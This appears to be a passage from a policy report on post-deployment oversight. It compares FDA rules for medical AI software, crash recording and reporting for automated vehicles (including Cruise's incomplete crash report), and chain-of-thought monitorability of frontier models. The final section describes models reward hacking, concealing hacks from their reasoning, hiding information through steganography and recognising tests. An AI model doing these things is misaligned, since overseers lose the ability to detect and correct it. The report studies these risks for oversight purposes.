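Under the fourth condition, whether software counts as a device depends partly on how open it is to the user. The FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, inputs and intended patients, explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, and alert the doctor to missing data. In one FDA example, a program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies is not a device if it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies those that best match the patient. In another, a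 program that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device because it does neither.

Makers therefore have a good reason to show doctors how their software works. This helps a doctor with an individual decision, but it does not require anyone to record how often the software was right.

The main change in January 2026 concerned software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA could reverse this without Congress because it is only a decision not to enforce the law.

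Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

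### A list of drugs and a sepsis alarm

Suppose a program reads a patient's cholesterol levels, age and sex from the medical record and gives the doctor a list of suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs. The program meets the first two conditions because its inputs are ordinary medical information. It meets the third because it offers a professional several options. If it also shows which guidelines it applied and how the patient fits them, and the doctor has time to check, the program is not a device.

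A second program reads the same kind of record and sounds an alarm when it detects signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third because the FDA considers the alarm a specific diagnostic output or directive. It fails the fourth as well, because a doctor who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the alarm. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent.

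The FDA can treat programs that otherwise do the same thing differently depending on how urgent their predictions are. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the FDA's leniency. If it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains subject to FDA oversight.

### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

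The FDA considers software that advises patients to be a device. One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose from the carbohydrates in a meal, a glucose reading and planned exercise. A patient could type the same numbers into a general-purpose chatbot and get a dose back. If the chatbot's maker says it is not for medical use, the maker can argue that it never intended the chatbot to treat anybody.

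The FDA's position on activity monitors gives this argument some support, because the agency treats a monitor as a medical device only if its maker specifically intends or markets it for a medical purpose. But a disclaimer in the terms of service does not make a wrong insulin dose less dangerous, and the guidance does not settle how much a disclaimer should count if the maker knows that many people ask the chatbot about their health, or advertises its medical knowledge.

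Relying on intended use can also discourage companies from openly offering products for medical use. A firm that designs a chatbot for patients and openly offers it for diagnosis may need FDA authorisation, while a firm whose general chatbot answers the same questions with a disclaimer may not. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that consumer AI tools were proliferating while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

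A chatbot for doctors is more likely to meet the four conditions for exclusion, provided it does not analyse images or signals. The fourth condition would be the hardest to meet. The chatbot's maker may have built it on another company's model and know little about the training data, and the chatbot may explain an answer fluently without revealing what produced it.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on generative AI in November 2024, to consider oversight throughout a product's life, and in November 2025, to consider digital mental health devices. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The FDA did not say which chatbots are devices, an omission that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*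 (2026) considers critically important for many developers. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA also left open whether its proposed approaches fit within its existing legal authority.

For products that are devices, the FDA suggested rating risk on two scales. One measures how far the software directs or takes action, from giving general information to acting on its own. The other measures the harm a wrong output could cause. Makers would test a product on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings, an approach loosely based on how physicians train.

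Generative AI devices would be difficult to test because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional methods, according to an FDA passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The underlying model may also change after the tests. Device makers would be responsible for evaluating the finished device, so the FDA asked how they could detect updates to another company's model. Model developers could choose whether to give the FDA a file of information, which device makers could refer to with permission.

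None of this is policy yet, and Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed several years later.

### What the maker of a device must show

The FDA can learn about a device in four main ways, but only one of them depends directly on what happens to patients.

| Source of information | What the FDA can learn | Does it track performance in use? |
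|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Test results and comparisons with existing devices | No |
| Predetermined change control plan | Which updates the maker expects and how it will test them | Only if the plan includes monitoring |
| Adverse-event reports | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Yes, but case by case |
| Inspection | The maker's procedures, complaints and other records | Only if the maker has collected the data |

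Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, which is for moderate-risk products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker does not have to test the device prospectively on people. If the older device had little evidence behind it, the new one can have little too. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes how this lack of evidence can pass along a chain of devices.

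In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the updates it expects to make to a device, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every year on new images, and release each version only if it performs at least as well as the previous one on a fixed test set. A change outside the plan, such as detecting another disease, could still need a new application.

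The first of these plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. They make it easier for makers to improve their software while giving the FDA some control over how they do so. However, a plan covers changes made by the maker, so it need not provide for any warning if the patients or the hospital's equipment change while the software stays the same.

FDA inspectors can also enter a maker's premises and examine its records, including complaint and adverse event files. They can check whether the maker investigated the problems it knew about. But they cannot tell from those files how accurate the software is in hospitals unless someone has compared its output with patients' true diagnoses.

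### What the adverse-event reports contain

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Importers and health facilities have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

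In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to a total of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 of these and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63 per cent. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices produced over 98 per cent of the reports, which does not fit their own table, where the four largest product types account for 82 per cent. By either figure, the reports are highly concentrated in a few products.

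A large number of reports does not show that a product is dangerous, because its maker may be unusually diligent about reporting or more people may use it. The database does not record how often people use each device. Some reports about the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

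The reports often lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32 per cent lacked the date and 30 per cent lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22 per cent lacked the date and 13 per cent lacked the occupation. These gaps matter for AI because a program's accuracy can depend on where it is used and by whom.

The classifications were also unreliable. In both reports classified as deaths, the reporters did not attribute the death to the device. Another manufacturer reported an injury after a heart analysis wrongly gave a patient a clean result, then concluded that a human analyst, not the software, was at fault. A count of injuries by device would not show this.

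### What recalls add

Recalls are another measure of failure, since a maker normally recalls a product only after somebody finds a problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled at least once, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43 per cent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

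Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.7. The odds were 5.9 times higher for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Larger sales could also explain some of the difference, because people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used product.

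Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found that 43 had been recalled. The rate was 2.6 per cent among devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 per cent among those without one and 7.2 per cent where the information was missing. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that missing information raised the risk of recall by 39 per cent, but the range was wide, from a 16 per cent reduction to a 252 per cent increase. Both studies suggest a plausible link between weak evidence and recalls, but neither can show that better trials would have prevented the recalls.

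It is also unclear how many recalls were related to AI. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 per cent of software sold alone. Some of the difference may come from faults in the equipment.

Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice in the 18 European countries studied. The researchers matched records by the names of devices and makers, so they may have missed some. Even so, problems serious enough for a recall often seem to have been discovered other than through these reports.

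### Why a slow loss of accuracy goes unreported

The reporting rules date from a time when medical devices were mainly hardware, such as stents and hip implants. When an implant breaks, a doctor can usually identify the part, the patient and the date. But diagnostic software makes some errors even when it works as designed. If a program gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues point out that the fault appears only across a group, for example if the program gives 100 patients an 80 per cent chance and only 30 have the disease.

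Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of lung cancers on scans, and its accuracy falls to 80 per cent after hospitals change their scanners. A hospital that scans 20 patients with lung cancer a year would expect the program to miss four cancers instead of two. But even at its original accuracy, the program would miss four or more in about 13 per cent of years by chance, so the hospital could not be confident that anything had changed. Across 50 such hospitals, the expected number of misses would rise from 100 to 200, which chance could not plausibly explain. Somebody would have to combine the hospitals' results to see this rise, and the reporting rules do not require it.

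A program's accuracy can fall because the patients come to differ from those in the training data (covariate shift) or because the relationship between symptoms and disease changes (concept drift). A program can also be accurate on average but less accurate for one age group or ethnic group. None of these problems is a reportable event in itself. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may just ignore it, and then nobody has a reason to file a report.

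### Proposals for monitoring performance

Babic and colleagues would require makers to report every three months if they had significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use had changed substantially. Makers would also submit performance updates and check whether similar patients got similar results. These updates and checks would reveal problems that no individual report could show, though a maker may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. Babic and colleagues also support labels that state which groups a device was tested on. A hospital could learn from a label that its patients differ from those groups, but not that the device had become less accurate.

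The Paragon Health Institute proposes two checks for AI devices whose unpredictability could harm patients. Makers would periodically rerun the software on existing test data, and registries would combine performance results from many health systems. Repeating the old tests takes little effort and would catch an update that made the software worse, but it would miss the lung-cancer problem above because the software would still give the same results on the old scans. The registries could detect that problem only if hospitals recorded the eventual diagnoses and shared them in a comparable form.

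Lee and colleagues suggest prospective tests before sale, or clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would give the maker a strong reason to collect results from hospitals, which the present system most lacks. It could also take useful products off the market when small firms cannot afford the studies.

The FDA has moved partly in the same direction for generative AI. In its 2026 discussion paper, it asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful products to patients sooner, but the monitoring would have to go well beyond MAUDE reports.

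## Recording and crash reporting in automated driving

Regulators have specified what automated vehicles must record in much more detail than they have for medical software, where reports often lack even the date of the event. Under a United Nations regulation in force since 2021, a car that can drive itself on a motorway must carry a recorder that shows whether the driver or the system was in control. The main US rule requires companies to report certain crashes. A record is of little help if its owner can choose what to pass on, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in October 2023 when it left the worst part of a crash out of its report.

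### Levels of automation and type approval

Both sets of rules depend on how much of the driving a system does. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, uses a standard scale. Level 1 systems help with either steering or speed. Above that:

- Level 2 systems can control steering and speed together, but the driver must pay attention throughout.
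- Level 3 systems do all the driving in some circumstances, and the driver must be ready to take over on request.
- Level 4 systems need no driver within certain limits, and level 5 systems need none anywhere.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which fit level 3. Once the driver switches the system on, it keeps the car in its lane at up to 130 km/h (60 km/h in the original version). It may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Whether the regulation applies therefore depends on both what the system does and the conditions in which it may operate.

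A national authority, rather than the manufacturer, decides whether a system complies. It must approve each type of vehicle, after a technical service has examined the design and tested a sample. It normally inspects production every two years and can withdraw its approval. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to the regulation.

### The recorder under Regulation 157

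The recorder stores a short entry whenever one of a fixed list of events occurs. The main ones are:

- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as roadworks, an unfastened seat belt or a fault;
- the system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre;
- the driver does not respond, and the system begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as stopping;
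- the system detects a collision, or it or the vehicle fails severely.

Each entry includes the date and time to within a second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version the car was running. Suppose a driver claims that the system was in control when the car hit a barrier. The recorder would show whether the driver had overridden the system by braking. If the braking and the collision happened in the same second, the recorder would still have to show which came first. But it need not store the car's speed, any images or what the sensors detected, so investigators could not rely on it to learn why the system failed to avoid the barrier.

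When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the capacity and must document it, but a footnote equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. A trip that ends with the system asking the driver to take over produces at least three entries, so the estimate allows for four or five such trips a day. Six months is also the AI Act's minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems.

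The data must survive a crash as severe as a standard crash test and remain retrievable if the car loses power. The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but does not prescribe a method. Anyone with the right equipment can read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must supply instructions.

National law decides who may access the recorded data, which may determine who is liable. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that in Great Britain, proof that the system was driving can make the company behind it liable instead of the person on board.

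The ordinary crash recorder, which UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers, has a different purpose. It records what happened to the car physically.

| | Automated driving recorder (Regulation 157) | Ordinary crash recorder (Regulation 160) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, failures, collisions | A speed change of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or the firing of air bags or similar devices |
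| What it stores | The event and its cause | Measurements such as speed, braking and seat belt use |
| Date and time | Yes | No |
| Capacity | Documented by the manufacturer | At least three events |
| Overwriting | Oldest entries first | Locked after the most serious events |

Neither recorder has to store sound or video. The ordinary one can miss a collision with a pedestrian. If a 1,900 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 40 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1.4 km/h, far less than the 8 km/h needed to trigger a recording. The recorder would normally capture the collision only if the car had a device such as a pop-up bonnet to protect pedestrians.

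### The 2026 UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, listed as Regulation 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after sale and the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

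The new rules go beyond Regulation 157 in two ways. First, manufacturers must continuously monitor how their vehicles perform on the road and report the results, whereas Regulation 157's recorder only stores data until somebody retrieves it. Second, according to TRL, the new recorder still logs who was in control but also stores a detailed series of measurements when an event such as a collision occurs, so that investigators can compare what the system did with what it should have done. An April 2026 correction to the draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made images compulsory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. Delegates amended the recording specifications again in June.

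Choosing what should trigger a recording has been difficult. OICA and CLEPA, trade groups for vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in a lorry, and too sensitive a trigger for a memory that must hold several months of data. Manufacturers may have other reasons to want fewer recordings, but false alarms would also be a problem for investigators if they overwrote the record of a real crash.

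The United States supported the new rules but has not said how it will use them domestically. NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on a draft of a parallel global regulation, including how that regulation might relate to future American measures.

### The US Standing General Order

NHTSA has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Its Standing General Order names the companies that must report, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, parts suppliers such as Bosch and chip firms such as Nvidia. Firms therefore cannot decide for themselves whether the order covers them, but a new firm does not have to report until NHTSA adds it.

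A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. The 30 seconds matter because a system may hand control back to the driver just before impact. A vehicle can also count as involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking allegedly caused another car to crash.

| Systems | What happened | Deadline |
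|---|---|---|
| Levels 2 to 5 | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company has notice |
| Levels 3 to 5 | A vehicle had to be towed away | Five days after the company has notice |
| Levels 3 to 5 | Other property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

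A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. It therefore cannot delay a report to investigate first. It must also update a five-day report when it learns something materially new. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

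These terms come from an April 2025 amendment that took effect that June. NHTSA kept the order's basic structure and significantly eased some of the duties, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021).

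The amended order also exempts some minor crashes. If another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, nobody has to report it, but if the robotaxi bumps the other car, the robotaxi's operator must report it. A crash in which a level 2 car hits a guardrail and needs towing is exempt if no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

The reporting duty lasts until April 2028, three years after the amendment. NHTSA (2026) has separately sought a three-year renewal of its approval to collect the reports.

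### What the crash data can show

NHTSA uses the reports to find possible safety defects and crashes that deserve further investigation. They suit that purpose fairly well because even one report can reveal a serious fault, but they are much less suitable for ranking companies by safety.

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Suppose one robotaxi company drives 50 million miles and reports 50 crashes, while another drives 2 million miles and reports 10. The second crashes five times as often per mile, but could look safer because it reports fewer crashes. Reports on medical devices have the same weakness. Even with the mileage, a comparison would have to account for whether the vehicles drove on city streets or motorways.

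Companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. A robotaxi operator that monitors its fleet will probably learn of almost every crash, while a company that sells level 2 cars to private owners may not learn of one unless the car transmits data or somebody complains. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous. NHTSA also warns that under earlier versions of the order, companies labelled some level 2 systems as fully automated and some fully automated systems as level 2. Because the amendment changed which crashes companies must report, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove that the vehicles had become safer.

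NHTSA makes most of each report public, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outside researchers would need these items to work out why a crash happened.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to prosecutors cited in Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024), the car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over.

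Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported the crash to NHTSA but did not mention the dragging. Another driver had caused the first collision, so NHTSA might have learned little about Cruise's software from that collision alone. The dragging, however, happened because the car failed to detect a person and then moved off, which is the kind of defect the reports are meant to reveal.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge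 as long as the company keeps to its terms. The terms included cooperating with investigators and sending prosecutors annual reports for three years. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for its timely internal investigation and offer to cooperate.

A recorder built to Regulation 157 might have logged the collision but would not have shown the woman under the car. SAE International's voluntary standard, *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), recommends keeping data from the five seconds before a crash, and impact and rollover sensor data for up to a quarter of a second afterwards. That recording would have ended before the dragging began, but images recorded under the draft UN rules would have included it if the car moved off within seven seconds of the trigger.

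The main problem was that Cruise knew more than it reported, which a better recorder would not have solved. The company admitted falsifying its report to influence the investigation. NHTSA's order still relies on the company's own account. The items a company must update include the vehicle's movement before the crash but not after it, so the company would have to describe any later movement in the written account.

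A stronger rule would require companies to preserve the full recording, from before the first contact until the vehicle is parked or removed, and to send it to NHTSA with the report. NHTSA already has broad powers to demand information, but it first has to suspect that something is missing. Full recordings would show bystanders and could reveal how a company's software works, so NHTSA would have to keep them confidential. These drawbacks seem acceptable for crashes in which somebody has died or gone to hospital.

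### Software without a crash

Several of these rules would also work for software outside driving. A short list of events to record would suit the AI Act's high-risk systems. A hiring program could record when a recruiter changes its ranking, just as a car records when a driver takes back control. The broad definition of notice would suit chatbots, since a company could not wait to confirm a user's complaint before reporting it. A company that hosts software could also count uses more easily than a carmaker can track the miles its customers drive, which would supply the measure of exposure that the crash data lacks.

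The trigger is much harder to transfer. A crash happens at a particular time and place, but bias in a hiring program has no such moment. A crash also often leaves damage and witnesses that an investigator can check against the company's report. A regulator could use substitute triggers, such as a blocked request or a user's complaint, but these might be as unreliable as sudden braking is for lorries. For a hosted service, a continuous log and mandatory reports at fixed intervals would often be better, where privacy law allows them.

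Open-weight models have no equivalent to a car's recorder, which is also part of the vehicle that authorities approve and works without any connection to the manufacturer.

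## Requiring readable reasoning from frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It can provide a fuller record than a car's recorder, which can show that the software was driving but not why it braked. A developer can have another AI system, the monitor, read the chain of thought and flag signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

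This record may become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the risks of a model released in September, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Companies make such disclosures voluntarily, and each measures monitorability in its own way. Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want leading developers to report five standard indicators. A regulator could go further by requiring access to the reasoning, setting a minimum level of monitorability, or restricting designs that let models reason in ways people can't read.

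### Why monitors can read a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) was the first joint statement on the subject by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several safety organisations. Its main argument concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all frontier models.

A transformer produces text one token at a time, passing information through a fixed series of layers for each token. A result from a later layer can return to an earlier one only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

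Hard tasks require written reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to early training on human writing, which leads models to use words roughly as people do. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which makes monitoring less reliable. Severe harms such as a sophisticated cyberattack probably require long planning, but some dangerous actions may need very little.

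Training practice has also helped, because developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded the final answer without grading the reasoning before it. Training has therefore put little pressure on the models to make their reasoning look acceptable. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have often first written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

### How the reasoning could become less informative

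Korbak and colleagues describe four threats:

- With more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, the text may drift away from ordinary English, because the reward does not depend on anyone understanding it.
- If developers grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite, the model may learn to write what the grader likes.
- Training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
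- New designs may let a model carry out long chains of steps inside the network without writing anything down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

Google has since found evidence for the second threat in a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The model's reasoning left out 11.2 per cent of its reward hacks (cases of gaming the score instead of doing the task) at the start of the run and 36.4 per cent by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. In a comparable run without visible reasoning for the training process to reward, such words stayed roughly constant. This is one small experiment, but the comparison suggests that training in general is unlikely to explain the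 change.

### Five conditions and what developers would disclose

Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring works only if five conditions hold. They propose a disclosure for each.

| Condition | What evaluators would measure | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes down its reasoning and needs to do so for hard tasks | Whether the text still exists, and whether the design lets the model reason without it | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
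| People can read the text | How easily a person could follow it, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy) | The average score for each type of task |
| The text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual computation | Results on three kinds of test | Scores before and after the later stages of training |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful actions it misses in standard scenarios | That share, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in daily use |
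| The text adds to what actions reveal (uplift) | The monitor's results with actions only, reasoning only, and both | The differences, by scenario and overall |

The first disclosure supports the others, because outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's scores without the raw text. Qualified outsiders would include governments, accredited researchers, independent verification organisations, and evaluators embedded at a developer. In one precedent, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, obtained raw reasoning from the developers in a pilot risk assessment.

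Access to Astra was patchier. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had three days for its tests and could read the reasoning on only two of those days. It compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sometimes could not get even summaries of the reasoning. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

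A language model would score readability after researchers calibrated it against human ratings. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessor. People can generally follow it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI printed plain-language translations next to the original reasoning in a recent account of misbehaving agents.

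A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in three ways, and each needs a different kind of test. First, the model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. A tester can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the words may only give the model room to compute, without describing the computation. A tester can alter or remove some of them and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relied on their meaning. Third, the model could hide information in its exact choice of words (steganography). A tester can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then performs worse, the original wording probably contained information that a reader would miss.

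The last indicator, uplift, could show that readable reasoning is not worth protecting. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful acts from actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If the uplift later falls to zero, either the reasoning has become useless to the monitor or the monitor has improved enough to catch as many harmful acts from actions alone. In the second case, developers would have little reason to sacrifice performance to keep the reasoning readable.

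### How the indicators scored

Davies and Bearman chose these indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from one to five on each of five criteria: how informative it is, whether a method exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers can collect it, and whether companies would realistically agree to report it. The totals ranged from 11 to 22 out of 25.

| Candidate | Total | Outside verification | Chosen |
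|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to reasoning | 22 | 5 | Yes |
| Faithfulness tests (three kinds) | 19 to 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Detection rate of the monitor | 19 | 3 | Yes |
| Readability | 18 | 4 | Yes |
| Failures of monitors in real use | 18 | 3 | No |
| Architecture details | 17 | 3 | Yes |
| Uplift | 16 | 2 | Yes |
| Training pressure on the reasoning | 12 | 1 | No |

The list generally includes the best candidate for each condition, so uplift is on it and real failures are not, despite their higher total score. Small differences in score mean little, because one author assigned the scores, the other reviewed them, and the scale defines only its end points. About ten outside researchers commented on the top candidates.

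Training pressure is a more serious omission. Davies and Bearman call it the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, but reject it as an indicator because outsiders cannot verify it and companies consider their training methods highly sensitive. The chosen indicators could therefore reveal a decline in readability without showing its cause.

Davies and Bearman then audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three had reported uplift in full and the other four indicators only in part. A company got partial credit if, for example, it used a single test or provided summaries instead of raw text. They conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, since at least one company has reported each. But their table fully supports this only for uplift, which is also the hardest of the five for outsiders to verify.

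### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability with methods from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Astra does a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The question might be whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it gamed a coding test. The score combines two rates:

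score = share of true cases that the monitor catches × share of other cases that it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of true cases and clears 80 per cent of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the other cases.

A monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer. A monitor given only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but a monitor given everything generally did worse. OpenAI's own system monitors everything.

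OpenAI and AISI also measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder in future:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problems it can solve half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

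The first test measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, with harmless instructions such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to leave out something incriminating. An earlier OpenAI study found that models struggled to control their reasoning even when they knew somebody was monitoring them. The last row suggests that Astra can do about nine times as much mathematical work without writing anything for a monitor to read. AISI warns that this figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training, and makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

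OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When a task required long reasoning, a monitor with access to everything could still detect the reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives two reasons: the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The second reason is weaker because models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, so it does not consider the low rate of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo could discover this only by reading the reasoning, so a further loss of monitorability would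 also make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

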